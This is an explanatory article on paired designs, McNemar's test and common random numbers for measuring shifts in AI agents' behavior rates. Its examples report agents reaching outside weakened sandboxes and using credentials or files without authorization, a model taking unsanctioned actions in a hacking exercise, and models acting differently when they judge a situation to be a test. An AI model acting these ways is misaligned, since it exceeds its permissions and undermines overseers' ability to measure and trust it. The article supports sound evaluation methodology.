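# Paired designs, common random numbers and other variance reduction in behavioral evaluations of AI agents

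## What a behavioral comparison measures and why small shifts are expensive

Variance reduction methods give a more precise estimate from a fixed number of random runs. Analysts who simulate queues or nuclear reactors have used them since at least the 1950s, because simulation results vary from run to run and each run takes computer time. Tests of AI agents have the same problem. An agent is a language model that works toward a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, and reading the results. It may behave well on one attempt at a task and badly on the next, so an evaluator has to run it many times to estimate how often it misbehaves, and many more times to find out whether an update changed that frequency.

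### Episodes, scores and rates

A behavioral evaluation measures how often an agent does a particular thing, such as refusing a request, deceiving a user or taking resources it wasn't given. Its unit is the episode, which is one complete run of an agent on one task, from the first prompt to the final score.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a current example from the AI company Anthropic. Siren tests whether an agent leaves its sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks it can reach. The agent gets a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and something outside the sandbox would help it finish. The test has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site DoNews. The task description may stress urgency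 or call for a search, but it never tells or authorizes the agent to leave the sandbox.

A checker or a judge scores each finished episode. A checker is an ordinary program that looks for a specific trace, such as a record that the agent opened a certain file. A judge is usually a second language model that grades the transcript, and a cut-off turns the grade into a yes or a no. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an example from an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge graded each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model took the situation for a test and acted on that belief. Anthropic reported that 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36 percent for another of its models, Opus 5.5.

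The behavior rate is the probability that an episode shows the behavior of interest, and it depends heavily on how that behavior is defined. 杨 reports that in Siren, Anthropic's newest models reached or tried to reach outside the sandbox in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios but used outside resources without reasonable authorization in only 0.6 to 1.6 percent.

A comparison needs two arms, which are the agents or configurations being compared. Each arm consists of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), its prompt and its settings. The arms may be an old and a new model, or one model under two prompts. Siren's builders compared prompts and found that the model reached outside the sandbox 68 to 96 percent less often when the system prompt described the sandbox and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission.

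A behavioral comparison estimates the shift, which is the difference between the two arms' behavior rates. Each arm has a rate on each task, and averaging those rates over the population of tasks the evaluator cares about gives pA for arm A and pB for arm B. The shift is pB − pA. The evaluator can't observe it directly and sees only a finite set of episodes on a finite set of tasks, so they have to work out how far chance could have moved the result.

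### Where the randomness comes from

Chance enters an episode at several points. The evaluator could have written or picked different tasks, some more tempting than others. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a random draw selects one. In a long episode, one early draw can lead the agent to run a different command and then get a different error message. The environment also varies: a search tool may return other results or time out, and a simulated user, often another language model, may answer differently. The judge may grade the same transcript 5 on one reading and 6 on the next.

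Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides this variation into two parts. Task noise (Wang's "data noise") comes from which tasks are in the evaluation. Sampling noise (Wang's "prediction noise") is the variation between repeated episodes on a fixed task. In the narrow sense, sampling noise comes only from the model's random choice of tokens, but an agent's environment and judge add further variation on the same task.

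Evaluators can hide sampling noise without removing the problem by running every task once or having the model always take its most probable token. Zhang, Cai and Chen object in *Beyond the Singular* that both practices leave the variation uncounted, and they show that several generations per prompt give a more accurate score. Always taking the most probable token also changes the agent, so its behavior rate may differ from the rate under the settings that users get.

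A judge's errors shrink the measured shift as well as adding noise. Suppose a judge misses 10 percent of the episodes that show the behavior and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. True rates of 10 and 12 percent would then be measured as 10.8 and 12.56 percent, so a shift of 2 points would appear as 1.76 points. By the sample-size formula derived below, the comparison would need about a third more episodes than it would with a perfect judge.

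### Variance, standard error and covariance

Variance measures how widely a random quantity scatters: it is the average squared distance from the mean. Score an episode 1 if it shows the behavior and 0 if it does not. With behavior rate p, a fraction p of episodes lie at distance 1 − p from the mean and the rest lie at distance p, so the variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

At a rate of 10 percent, the variance of a single episode's outcome, p(1 − p), is 0.09. The average of n independent episodes has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many episodes.

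A rate measured from a small sample is imprecise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise set by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The measured rate is 21 percent, with a standard error of √(0.209 × 0.791 / 43), or 6.2 points. About 95 percent of a bell-shaped distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its center, so the data are consistent with any true rate from roughly 9 to 33 percent. This range covers only chance variation between runs of the exercise, and other hacking tasks might give quite different rates.

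For a single episode on a randomly chosen task, the overall rate of the behavior determines the total variance, however that variance splits between task noise and sampling noise. At an overall rate of 10 percent, the variance is 0.09. If every task elicits the behavior one time in ten, all of this is sampling noise. If one task in ten elicits it every time and the others never do, it is all task noise. If a fifth of the tasks elicit it half the time and the rest never do, sampling noise contributes 0.05 and task noise 0.04.

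The split between task noise and sampling noise does matter once tasks are repeated. Anthropic's audit of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, comprised 2,300 sessions, about two for each of roughly 1,150 scenarios, according to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of the model's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests). With the in-between split just described, the variance of the measured rate would be 0.04/1,150 + 0.05/2,300, about the same as from 1,600 independent episodes. Repeating a scenario reduces sampling noise but not task noise. An evaluator who cares only about those exact scenarios can ignore task noise, but Wang considers this appropriate only in special cases, such as a driving-theory test whose questions are all public.

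A comparison involves two noisy scores, A and B, and it matters whether they tend to err together. Covariance captures this: it is the average product of the two scores' distances from their means, positive when they tend to be high together and zero when they are independent. Write a and b for those distances. Since (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab, taking averages gives

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

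Most techniques for comparing agents with fewer episodes rely on the covariance in the last term. If the arms run independently, the covariance is zero and the two variances add, which makes the difference noisier than either score alone. If both scores have variance σ² and their correlation (covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1) is ρ, the right-hand side becomes 2σ²(1 − ρ). A correlation of one half halves the variance of the difference and the number of episodes needed, while a negative correlation increases both.

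### How many episodes a shift costs

An evaluator can report a shift that doesn't exist or miss one that does. The significance level caps the chance of the first error, usually at 5 percent for false alarms in both directions combined (a "two-sided" test). Power is the chance of detecting a real shift of a given size, and the usual target is 80 percent.

These two numbers fix the sample size. Let each arm run n independent episodes, and let s be the standard error of the measured shift:

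s² = [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] / n.

If the true shift were zero, the measured one would land more than 1.96s from zero only 5 percent of the time, so the evaluator declares a shift when the measurement passes that line. Now suppose the true shift has size D. Measurements scatter around D, and 80 percent of them fall above the point D − 0.84s. For 80 percent power that point must sit on the line, so D − 0.84s = 1.96s, or D = 2.80s. Squaring and solving for n gives

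n = (1.96 + 0.84)² [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] / (pA − pB)².

If an update raises the rate of a behavior from 10 to 12 percent, the agent shows it 20,000 more times in a million episodes. The per-episode variances at the two rates sum to 0.09 + 0.1056 = 0.1956, and the squared shift is 0.0004. Detecting the shift therefore takes about 3,840 episodes per arm, or 7,680 in all.

An evaluator who stops at 500 per arm has a standard error of 2 points, as large as the true shift, and about a 17 percent chance of detecting it. Only a measured shift above 3.9 points counts as significant, so any correct detection overestimates the true shift, putting it at nearly double its actual size or more.

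The same formula gives the minimum detectable shift for a given n, which is the smallest true shift that the test finds with 80 percent probability at the two-sided 5 percent level. This is larger than the smallest observed difference that reaches significance, and the two are easy to confuse. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an independent comparison of two models that score around 50 percent needs an observed gap of 11 points to reach significance. A true gap of 11 points would reach significance only about half the time, and the minimum detectable shift is about 15 points.

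Published rates for AI agents are now often closer together than this. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a November 2026 test in which Anthropic ran Claude Mythos 5.2 in a weakened sandbox. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for the older Mythos 5. A few dozen episodes would establish the drop from 39 percent, but distinguishing 3.1 from 3.3 percent would take roughly 120,000 independent episodes per model.

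The table applies the formula to a range of shifts.

| Rates compared | Shift | Episodes per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 32% and 21% (Siren, reaching outside, highest and lowest of the newest models) | 11 points | 250 |
| 10% and 15% | 5 points | 680 |
| 43% and 36% (test awareness, Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5) | 7 points | 760 |
| 1.6% and 0.6% (Siren, unauthorized use, highest and lowest of the newest models) | 1 point | 1,700 |
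| 10% and 12% (running example) | 2 points | 3,840 |
| 10% and 11% | 1 point | 14,700 |
| 1% and 1.2% | 0.2 points | 42,700 |
| 3.3% and 3.1% (outside credentials or files, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) | 0.2 points | 120,000 |

The behaviors that worry evaluators most are often rare. Rare behaviors have low variance, so a one-point shift takes far fewer episodes to detect near 1 percent than near 10 percent. But shifts in rare behaviors also tend to be smaller, which makes them harder to detect. Detecting a one-fifth relative increase takes 3,840 episodes per arm when the rate starts at 10 percent and eleven times as many when it starts at 1 percent.

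Suppose each model runs one independent episode on each of 1,700 scenarios, about the size of Siren. At these rates, the standard error of the shift would be 0.6 points, three times the gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Starting from 3.3 percent, the test could reliably detect a fall to 1.8 percent or a rise to 5.2 percent, but not changes much smaller than these. It also would not show that the two models behave alike, because the data would be consistent with a true rate for Mythos 5.2 anywhere from 1.4 points below that of Opus 5.5 to 1 point above it.

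An evaluator can make a comparison more precise by running more episodes, or get the same precision without extra runs by reducing the variance that each episode contributes. Giving both arms the same tasks, or even the same random draws, increases the covariance between their scores, so shared luck cancels in the difference. Within a single arm, the evaluator can pair each run with one that uses the opposite random draws, so that good and bad luck tend to offset each other. If part of the luck in an episode can be measured, such as how insistent the simulated user was, the evaluator can estimate its effect on the score and subtract it. Done properly, these methods reduce the variance of the estimates without changing the behavior rates being estimated. Sharing tasks is the easiest method to start with because it doesn't require control over random numbers.

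## Running both agents on the same tasks

When each arm gets its own random sample of tasks, one arm may happen to draw more tempting tasks than the other. A paired design removes this source of error. Both arms attempt the same N tasks, and for each task the evaluator computes the paired difference, which is arm B's score minus arm A's. The average of these differences estimates the shift, and its standard error depends only on how widely the differences scatter from task to task:

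standard error = √[Var(B − A) / N].

Many teams already run every new model on the same test suite, but they lose the benefit of pairing if they then compare average scores as though each model had faced different tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argued against this at a time when reports on language models rarely gave error bars. Miller recommended methods that other sciences had used for decades: giving a standard error with every score, widening it when questions come in related groups, collecting several answers to each question, comparing two models through their question-by-question differences, and calculating beforehand whether an evaluation is large enough.

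Miller splits each score into the agent's average score on that task and a random deviation from it. If the agents run independently, their deviations are uncorrelated, so any covariance between their scores comes from the tasks. The covariance is positive when tasks that often elicit the behavior from one agent also tend to elicit it from the other.

In the earlier case, a fifth of the tasks elicit the behavior half the time and the rest never do. If an update changes nothing, each arm's score has a variance of 0.09, made up of 0.04 task noise and 0.05 sampling noise. With separate tasks, the difference between the arms has a variance of 0.18. With shared tasks, the task noise cancels because both arms have the same rate on every task, and the variance falls to the sampling noise of the two arms, 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. The correlation between the two arms' scores is then 0.04/0.09, or 0.44.

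Pairing doesn't reduce variance if every task elicits the behavior equally often, because there is then no variation between tasks to remove. It increases variance only if the tasks that elicit the behavior most often from one agent tend to elicit it least often from the other. Miller expects positive correlations even between unrelated models and calls the reduction in variance "free".

### Discordant pairs and McNemar's test

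With yes-or-no scores, the paired difference is 1 if only arm B shows the behavior, −1 if only arm A does, and 0 if they agree. A pair in which exactly one arm shows the behavior is discordant. Let qB be the fraction of pairs in which only B shows it and qA the fraction in which only A does. The shift is then qB − qA. The squared difference is 1 for every discordant pair and 0 for the rest, so its average is qA + qB, and

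Var(B − A) = (qA + qB) − (qB − qA)².

In words, the variance is the discordance rate minus the squared shift. The same quantity in terms of the correlation ρ is

Var(B − A) = pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB) − 2ρ√[pA(1 − pA) pB(1 − pB)].

In the running example, agent A shows the behavior on 10 percent of tasks and agent B on 12 percent. If their outcomes on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference within a pair falls from 0.1956 to 0.0981. B alone then shows the behavior in 5.9 percent of pairs, and A alone in 3.9 percent.

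The psychologist Quinn McNemar published the standard test for such data in 1947. If there is no shift, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b pairs in which only B shows the behavior and c in which only A does, the evaluator computes

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and declares a shift when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. An exact version takes the probabilities directly from coin tosses and suits small counts.

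Garg, Mitra and colleagues applied the test to refusals in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026). They gave four models the same 199 harmful prompts, with and without a note saying the conversation was a scored safety test. On the English prompts, Qwen3-32B refused 80.9 percent without the note and 91.5 percent with it. It refused 22 prompts only with the note and one only without it, so z is 21/√23, or 4.4. The paired standard error is 2.3 points, while an analysis that ignored the pairing would give 3.4.

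Pairing mattered more for a subtler change. Two other notes told the model about logging, and one of these also mentioned review by a safety team. Qwen3-32B refused 11 English prompts only when the note mentioned the safety team and one only when it did not, so its refusal rate was 5 points higher with the mention. If the mention had no effect, the exact test gives a probability of 0.006 for a split at least this uneven. An unpaired analysis would put the same difference at 1.35 standard errors, well short of significance. But Garg and colleagues ran 24 such tests, and this result was not significant after they corrected for that number.

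*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) simulated five versions of the paired test with 500 tasks. All of them kept the false-alarm rate within 1.1 points of the intended 5 percent. The exact version had slightly less power than McNemar's usual formula, 76 percent against 79, but this small loss is worth accepting when there are few discordant pairs. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that error bars based on the bell curve are usually much too narrow on small benchmarks.

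The number of tasks needed follows from the same argument as before, with the paired variance in place of the sum of two separate variances:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² [(qA + qB) − (qB − qA)²] / (qB − qA)².

For the running example, this gives about 1,925 pairs, or 3,850 episodes, compared with 7,680 for independent arms. About 190 of those pairs should be discordant, split 114 to 76. The formula requires a guess at the discordance rate, which can come from a pilot. A pilot of 200 pairs would contain about 20 discordant ones, enough to estimate the required N only to within about a fifth either way. The discordance rate can never be smaller than the shift, which limits how much any coupling can help.

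### Task noise and sampling noise after pairing

The variance of a paired difference has a task part, T, and a sampling part, S. S is the sum of the two arms' sampling noise. T is the variance, across tasks, of the difference between the arms' behavior rates, so it measures how unevenly the update affects the tasks rather than how tempting they are. If an update raises the rate by exactly 2 percentage points on every task, T is zero. If it instead raises the rate from 0 to 100% on one task in fifty and leaves the others unchanged, the average increase is the same, but T is 0.0196.

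If each arm runs every task K times and the evaluator averages the repeats, the variance of the measured shift is

(T + S/K) / N.

Wang compared every pair of models on a wide range of tests, using millions of scored answers from public leaderboards and controlled experiments. Some tests had many answers per question. MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, had 1,000 answers to each problem from each model. With that many answers, Wang could estimate each model's success rate on each problem and so separate T from S.

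When the models answered the same questions, sampling noise was usually larger than task noise, with a standard error about twice as large on MATH500. For a single model's score, task noise is often larger than sampling noise. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that differences between questions made up 80 percent of the variance on the multiple-choice test MMLU.

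A companion table by Wang compares the noise in single scores and paired differences within one set of training experiments on SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 real software problems for an agent to fix. A single model's score has a standard error of 2.2 points. Task noise alone would give 1.8, so it accounts for two thirds of the variance. The paired difference between two models has a standard error of 1.9 points, and task noise alone would give 0.22, or about 1 percent of the variance. Nearly all the task noise cancels because the same problems are hard for different versions of one model. An independent comparison of two such models would have a standard error of about 3.1 points, so pairing alone lowers it by about 40 percent. Repeated runs can reduce almost all the noise that remains.

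Wang's figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, show why the two measures work best together. The table gives the smallest observed gap, in percentage points, that is statistically significant for two models scoring near 50 percent.

| | One answer per problem | Many answers, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Independent analysis | 11 | 8 |
| Paired analysis | 8 | 2–4 |

Pairing alone leaves the sampling noise, and averaging alone leaves the task noise. The minimum detectable shifts are about 1.4 times these gaps.

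Wang also compared two training runs that started from the same version of a model, scoring each on SWE-bench Verified as training went on. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. A paired analysis with one attempt per problem gave a z-score of 1.7, just short of significance, and averaging each problem's score over five consecutive versions raised it to 3.5. Wang estimates that the task standard error in these runs was about a sixth of the sampling standard error, and with that ratio the formula above predicts a rise to 3.6. Averaging successive versions requires no extra episodes, but the result describes a stretch of training rather than any single version that a company might release.

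Wang found that with one run per task, the paired variance is usually close to pA(1 − pA), the variance of one arm's score. Two independent arms would have twice that variance, so the rule implies a correlation of about one half, as in the running example. Wang's explanation is that most problems are nearly always solved or nearly always failed. In the statistical model that fits this pattern, half of each score's variance is task noise, which similar AI models share.

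All of Wang's data come from tests that measure whether answers are correct, and behaviors may follow a different pattern. Garg and colleagues estimated the correlation between responses to the same prompt, across models, languages and notes, at 0.45 for harmful prompts and 0.31 for benign ones, which the models seldom refused. Their models always took the most probable token, so ordinary sampling could well lower both figures. For a rare behavior, planning with a correlation from a pilot is safer than planning with 0.5.

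### More tasks or more repeats

In the running example, suppose the paired variance of 0.098 consists of a task part of 0.008 and a sampling part of 0.090. The table shows the minimum detectable shift for several ways of allocating episodes.

| Tasks | Runs per arm on each task | Episodes per arm | Minimum detectable shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,925 | 1 | 1,925 | 2.0 points |
| 385 | 1 | 385 | 4.5 points |
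| 385 | 5 | 1,925 | 2.3 points |
| 385 | 8 | 3,080 | 2.0 points |
| 385 | no limit | no limit | 1.3 points |

For a fixed number of episodes, new tasks always do at least as well as repeats, because they reduce both parts of the variance. Repeats do nearly as well when the task part is small, as in the third row, and they are the only option for an evaluator who has run out of tasks.

New tasks also cost money to write and check. Suppose that each one costs as much as c pairs of runs. N tasks with K repeats then cost N(c + K), and multiplying this by the variance gives (T + S/K)(c + K), which no longer depends on N. The product is smallest at

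K = √(cS/T).

If a task costs as much as four pairs of runs, the best K in this example is 6.7. With seven repeats per task, the evaluator needs 410 tasks and 2,870 pairs of runs to detect a 2-point shift, for a total cost equal to 4,510 pairs. With one repeat, the evaluator would need 1,925 tasks, and the total cost would equal 9,625 pairs.

The gain from repeats levels off once S/K is well below T. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, going from one to ten answers per question lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, but no number of repeats would bring it below 6.6. Cheng, Du and colleagues use the disagreement between repeats to decide how narrow an error bar can safely be (*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, 2026). On the coding test LiveCodeBench, with 1,100 outputs per configuration, their method narrowed the error bars by a median of 30.6 percent compared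 with uniform random sampling. Those error bars are for one model's score, in which task noise usually plays a larger part than in a paired difference.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens, is a poor substitute for repeats. Miller gives an example with true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At the normal temperature, the variance of a question's score is 1/4, made up of 1/12 task noise and 1/6 sampling noise. At temperature zero, the full 1/4 is task noise, which repeats can't reduce. Agents still have some sampling noise at temperature zero. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason et al., 2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that whole-test scores at that setting varied between runs with a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points.

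The task remains the unit of analysis even when each arm repeats it. The evaluator averages the repeats to get one score per arm on each task, then applies the paired standard error to the N differences. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two configurations on five tasks. On a single run, one configuration led by 0.054, and its lead of 0.300 on one task was enough to account for the overall lead. Running each configuration three times per task still gave only five paired differences. With so few, the threshold for significance rises from 1.96 to 2.78 standard errors. Treating the 15 pairs of runs as independent would have made the result look more certain than it was.

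### What pairing saves on public leaderboards

Kotawala measured the savings on real test results. The first data set contained question-by-question scores for five small open models on four tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, for a total of 40 comparisons. In every comparison, the formula for independent samples required more questions than the paired formula. The median ratio was 2.15, and the ratios ranged from 1.33 to 5.39. They closely followed 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores, so the median corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53, near the value that Wang's rule implies. Kotawala attributes the independent formula to Miller, but Miller's own sample-size formula is paired.

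To check the paired formula, Kotawala drew 1,000 random samples of the recommended size for each of three of the comparisons and ran McNemar's test on every sample. The test detected the difference in 80 to 83 percent of samples, close to the intended 80.

Multiplying the sample size from a calculator for independent groups by 1 − ρ is a common shortcut, but it can give half the number of tasks needed. It works if the calculator returns the full requirement for each of two groups. For rates of 65 and 60 percent, that requirement is about 1,470 tasks, and a correlation of ρ = 0.3 reduces it to 1,030, close to the correct 1,028. But a formula that allows for the noise of only one group gives 736, which the shortcut reduces to 515. Kotawala proves that the error approaches a factor of two as the rates get closer, and finds the same factor on the leaderboard data.

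Kotawala reports that Jacob Cohen's 1988 textbook, the program G*Power and the R package pwr all give 736. For pwr at least, this looks like a mix-up, because its two-group function uses a formula that gives 1,471 and its one-group function gives 736. An evaluator can catch the problem with any tool by checking that its output before the adjustment matches the formula for independent arms.

Kotawala then asked which published rankings are based on enough questions. A comparison counts as resolved if the test has at least as many questions as the paired formula requires for a gap of the observed size, which means a z-score of at least 2.80. Of the 40 comparisons, 11 were unresolved. They included all seven with gaps of 2 points or less and none with gaps above 5 points. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions, four of the nine comparisons between neighbors in the top ten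 were unresolved. Correcting for all 40 comparisons multiplies the required number of questions by 2.11 and raises the number unresolved among them from 11 to 14.

This standard is stricter than ordinary statistical significance, so an unresolved gap may still be real. The models in eighth and ninth place on MMLU-Pro differed by 0.86 points. One answered 787 questions correctly that the other missed, and the reverse happened on 684. McNemar's test gives a probability of 0.007 for such a split by chance, but the gap is still unresolved because meeting the standard would take 13,086 questions, more than MMLU-Pro has.

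Comparing closely related models takes far fewer questions. The top two on MMLU-Pro, calme-3.2 and calme-3.1, disagreed on only 3 percent of questions, so a gap of 1.18 points required 1,697 questions. The models in fifth and sixth place, Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz, disagreed on 26 percent, and their larger gap of 1.88 points required 5,787. Comparing an agent before and after a small update may not bring the same saving, because long agent episodes contain much more sampling noise than multiple-choice answers, and even two identical agents may disagree often.

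### Tasks that come in groups

The formulas so far treat tasks as independent draws, but evaluators often write many variants of one scenario, and each variant adds less information than a new scenario would. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) scored a model on sets of 100 school mathematics problems. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. The effect of grouping by software project was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

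In a paired comparison, what matters is whether the differences between the arms are similar within a group. If an average group has m tasks and the paired differences within it have correlation r, the required number of tasks grows by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)r.

Even a small r matters when groups are large. Kotawala grouped the MMLU-Pro questions into their 14 subjects, about 859 questions each. Between the models in fourth and fifth place, r was only 0.036, but the design effect was 31.5, which raised the number of questions required from 433 to 13,621. The gap between these models came mainly from certain subjects. Of the nine comparisons, six were unresolved, up from four. When Kotawala randomly resampled the subjects, five or six were unresolved in 99.9 percent of cases.

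The result depends on how the evaluator defines the groups. Random groups left four comparisons unresolved, half-subjects left five, and groups based on difficulty left all nine. Qiu warns that the formula fits any grouping that explains some of the variance, whether or not the tasks share a source. The correction is appropriate when another version of the test could have included different groups. If the 14 subjects are the only ones of interest, every version would include all of them, so variation between subjects adds no uncertainty to the overall shift.

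An evaluation with few groups gives a poor estimate of how much groups vary. In Qiu's test with ten templates, the 95 percent error bars Qiu calculated by resampling the templates contained the true score only 85 percent of the time. Using a correlation estimated from other questions raised this to between 93 and 98 percent.

Siren's 1,700 scenarios share 26 flawed sandboxes, about 65 to a sandbox. If the paired differences within a sandbox had a correlation of 0.01, the design effect would be 1.64, and the scenarios would give about as much information as 1,030 independent ones. Paraphrases of a single task are grouped in the same way, and their correlation is usually much higher.

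## Common random numbers in simulation

Running both agents on the same tasks removes the effect of chance in which tasks the evaluator picked, but each agent's results on a given task still vary by chance. Common random numbers can remove some of that variation by using the same random draws for both systems. The method comes from computer simulation, where the analyst controls every source of chance.

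Suppose a workshop is considering replacing its only machine with one that takes a fifth less time per job. An analyst could simulate some days with each machine and compare how long jobs spend in the shop. With separate random draws, the new machine might get busier days and look slower. With shared draws, both machines get the same jobs. Say three jobs arrive at minutes 2, 3 and 9, and the old machine needs 4, 5 and 1 minutes for them. It finishes them at minutes 6, 11 and 12, so a job spends 5 minutes in the shop on average. The new machine needs 3.2, 4 and 0.8 minutes and finishes at minutes 5.2, 9.2 and 10, so the average falls to about 3.5 minutes. Because the jobs are identical, the whole difference comes from the machine.

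Common random numbers are about as old as computer simulation. Kahn and Marshall (1953), in *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations*, listed "correlation of samples" first among three ways to get by with fewer runs. Kahn and Mann (1957), in *Monte Carlo*, illustrated it with a casino owner who wants to swap the roles of 3 and 4 in a dice game. Under the old rules, a player who opens with a 3 loses at once, while a player who opens with a 4 keeps throwing and wins if another 4 comes up before a 7. Scoring the same throws under both sets of rules is better than playing separate games under each, because games that open with any other number then add nothing to the difference. For a one-dollar bet, the difference between the rules has a variance of 2.0 with separate throws and 0.17 with shared ones, so sharing cuts the number of games needed by a factor of 12.

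Textbooks now treat common random numbers as the usual way to compare simulated designs. *8.6 Comparing System Configurations*, a chapter of an online simulation textbook, likens the technique to having the same worker try two work methods.

### When shared draws help

A coupling is a rule for drawing two random outcomes jointly that leaves the distribution of each unchanged. Common random numbers are a coupling because each design, taken alone, still receives ordinary random draws. The mean for each design is therefore unchanged, and the average difference between the runs still estimates the difference between the means.

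Using the same random draws for two designs changes only the variance of the estimated difference between them. Each design's own variance stays the same, so shared draws reduce the variance of the difference exactly when they make the covariance between the two outputs positive. The analyst takes fresh draws for each new pair of runs, so the pairs are independent and the paired standard error still applies.

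The covariance can't be negative if both systems respond to every draw in the same direction. The proof for a single draw is short. Let U be a uniform draw, meaning a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and let f(U) and g(U) be the results of the two systems, neither of which ever falls as U rises. Take a second, independent uniform draw V. The product

[f(U) − f(V)] × [g(U) − g(V)]

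is never negative, because neither bracket can be positive when the other is negative. The average of this product is 2 Cov(f(U), g(U)), so the covariance is zero or positive.

The result extends to any number of independent draws, as long as increasing any one draw moves both systems' results in the same direction. That direction can differ from draw to draw. In the workshop, with either machine, a longer job increases the average time in the shop and a longer gap between arrivals reduces it.

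Common random numbers can also increase variance, as Wright and Ramsay (1979) found in *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* when they simulated a typical inventory model in which shared draws produced a negative correlation. Heidelberger and Iglehart (1979) published conditions that guarantee a reduction in variance, but these suit systems whose state can be described by a single number, such as the length of one queue.

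Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, looked at the timing of events instead, because a factory with many queues has no natural order from low to high. In their model each pending event, such as the next arrival or the end of the current job, has a clock that runs down to zero. They set two conditions:

- **Noninterruption:** once an event's clock has started, no other event stops it.
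- **Permutability:** if the same events happen in a different order, the same events are pending afterward.

The workshop meets both conditions. An arrival doesn't cancel the job in progress, and swapping an arrival with a completion leaves the same queue. Glasserman and Yao prove that in any such system, the time of every event follows from the clock times through addition, maxima and minima alone. For the single machine,

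finish of job n = work time of job n + max(arrival of job n, finish of job n − 1).

None of these operations can lower the result when an input rises, so a longer work time or a longer gap between arrivals never makes a job finish earlier. Shared draws therefore can't increase the variance of a difference in finishing times, as long as larger draws always give longer clock times. Glasserman and Yao also prove that identical draws are the best of all couplings that link each draw in one system only to its counterpart in the other.

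Permutability fails when two kinds of job share a queue and the model tracks them separately, because the kind that arrives first also goes into service first. If a new design brings in jobs of one kind sooner, jobs of the other kind finish later, and shared draws may increase the variance. A rule that lets urgent jobs interrupt work in progress violates noninterruption as well. But if the designs differ only in their work times, the order of arrivals can't change, and the guarantee holds even with two kinds of job. Glasserman and Yao recommend checking what happens when events change order, even for systems that meet the conditions only roughly.

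### The most that shared draws can save

Suppose a single uniform draw U between 0 and 1 decided both agents' outcomes in each pair of episodes in the running example. Agent A would show the behavior when U was below 0.10 and agent B when U was below 0.12, so their rates would stay at 10 and 12 percent. Both would show the behavior when U was below 0.10, only B would show it between 0.10 and 0.12, and neither would show it above 0.12. Two percent of pairs would be discordant, all in the same direction, and the variance of the paired difference would be 0.02 − 0.02² = 0.0196.

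The table compares this coupling with others that leave the two rates at 10 and 12 percent.

| How the two episodes are related | Both show the behavior | Exactly one does | Variance of the difference | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.2% | 19.6% | 0.1956 | 3,840 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 6.1% | 9.9% | 0.0981 | 1,925 |
| Same draw U for both | 10% | 2% | 0.0196 | 385 |
| U for A and 1 − U for B | 0% | 22% | 0.2196 | 4,310 |

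Sharing the random draw between the two agents cuts the required sample size to a tenth of what independent arms need. No other coupling can reduce it further, because the discordance rate already equals the size of the shift, which is the lowest it can be. Giving the agents opposite draws is worse than running them independently.

With 385 pairs, the evaluator would expect only about eight to be discordant, which is too few to rely on the bell curve. Under the exact version of McNemar's test, the evaluator needs at least six discordant pairs to declare a shift, because five coin tosses all land the same way with probability 6.25 percent and six with probability 3.1 percent. The chance of getting six or more from 385 pairs is 78 percent. The formula's answer of 385 is therefore nearly right, and about 395 pairs would raise the power to the intended 80 percent. McNemar's usual formula is unsuitable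 here because four discordant pairs in the same direction would be enough to declare a shift.

The saving grows as the shift gets smaller. With this coupling, the variance for a shift of size D is D − D², whatever the starting rate, so the number of pairs needed is about

N = 7.84 × (1/D − 1).

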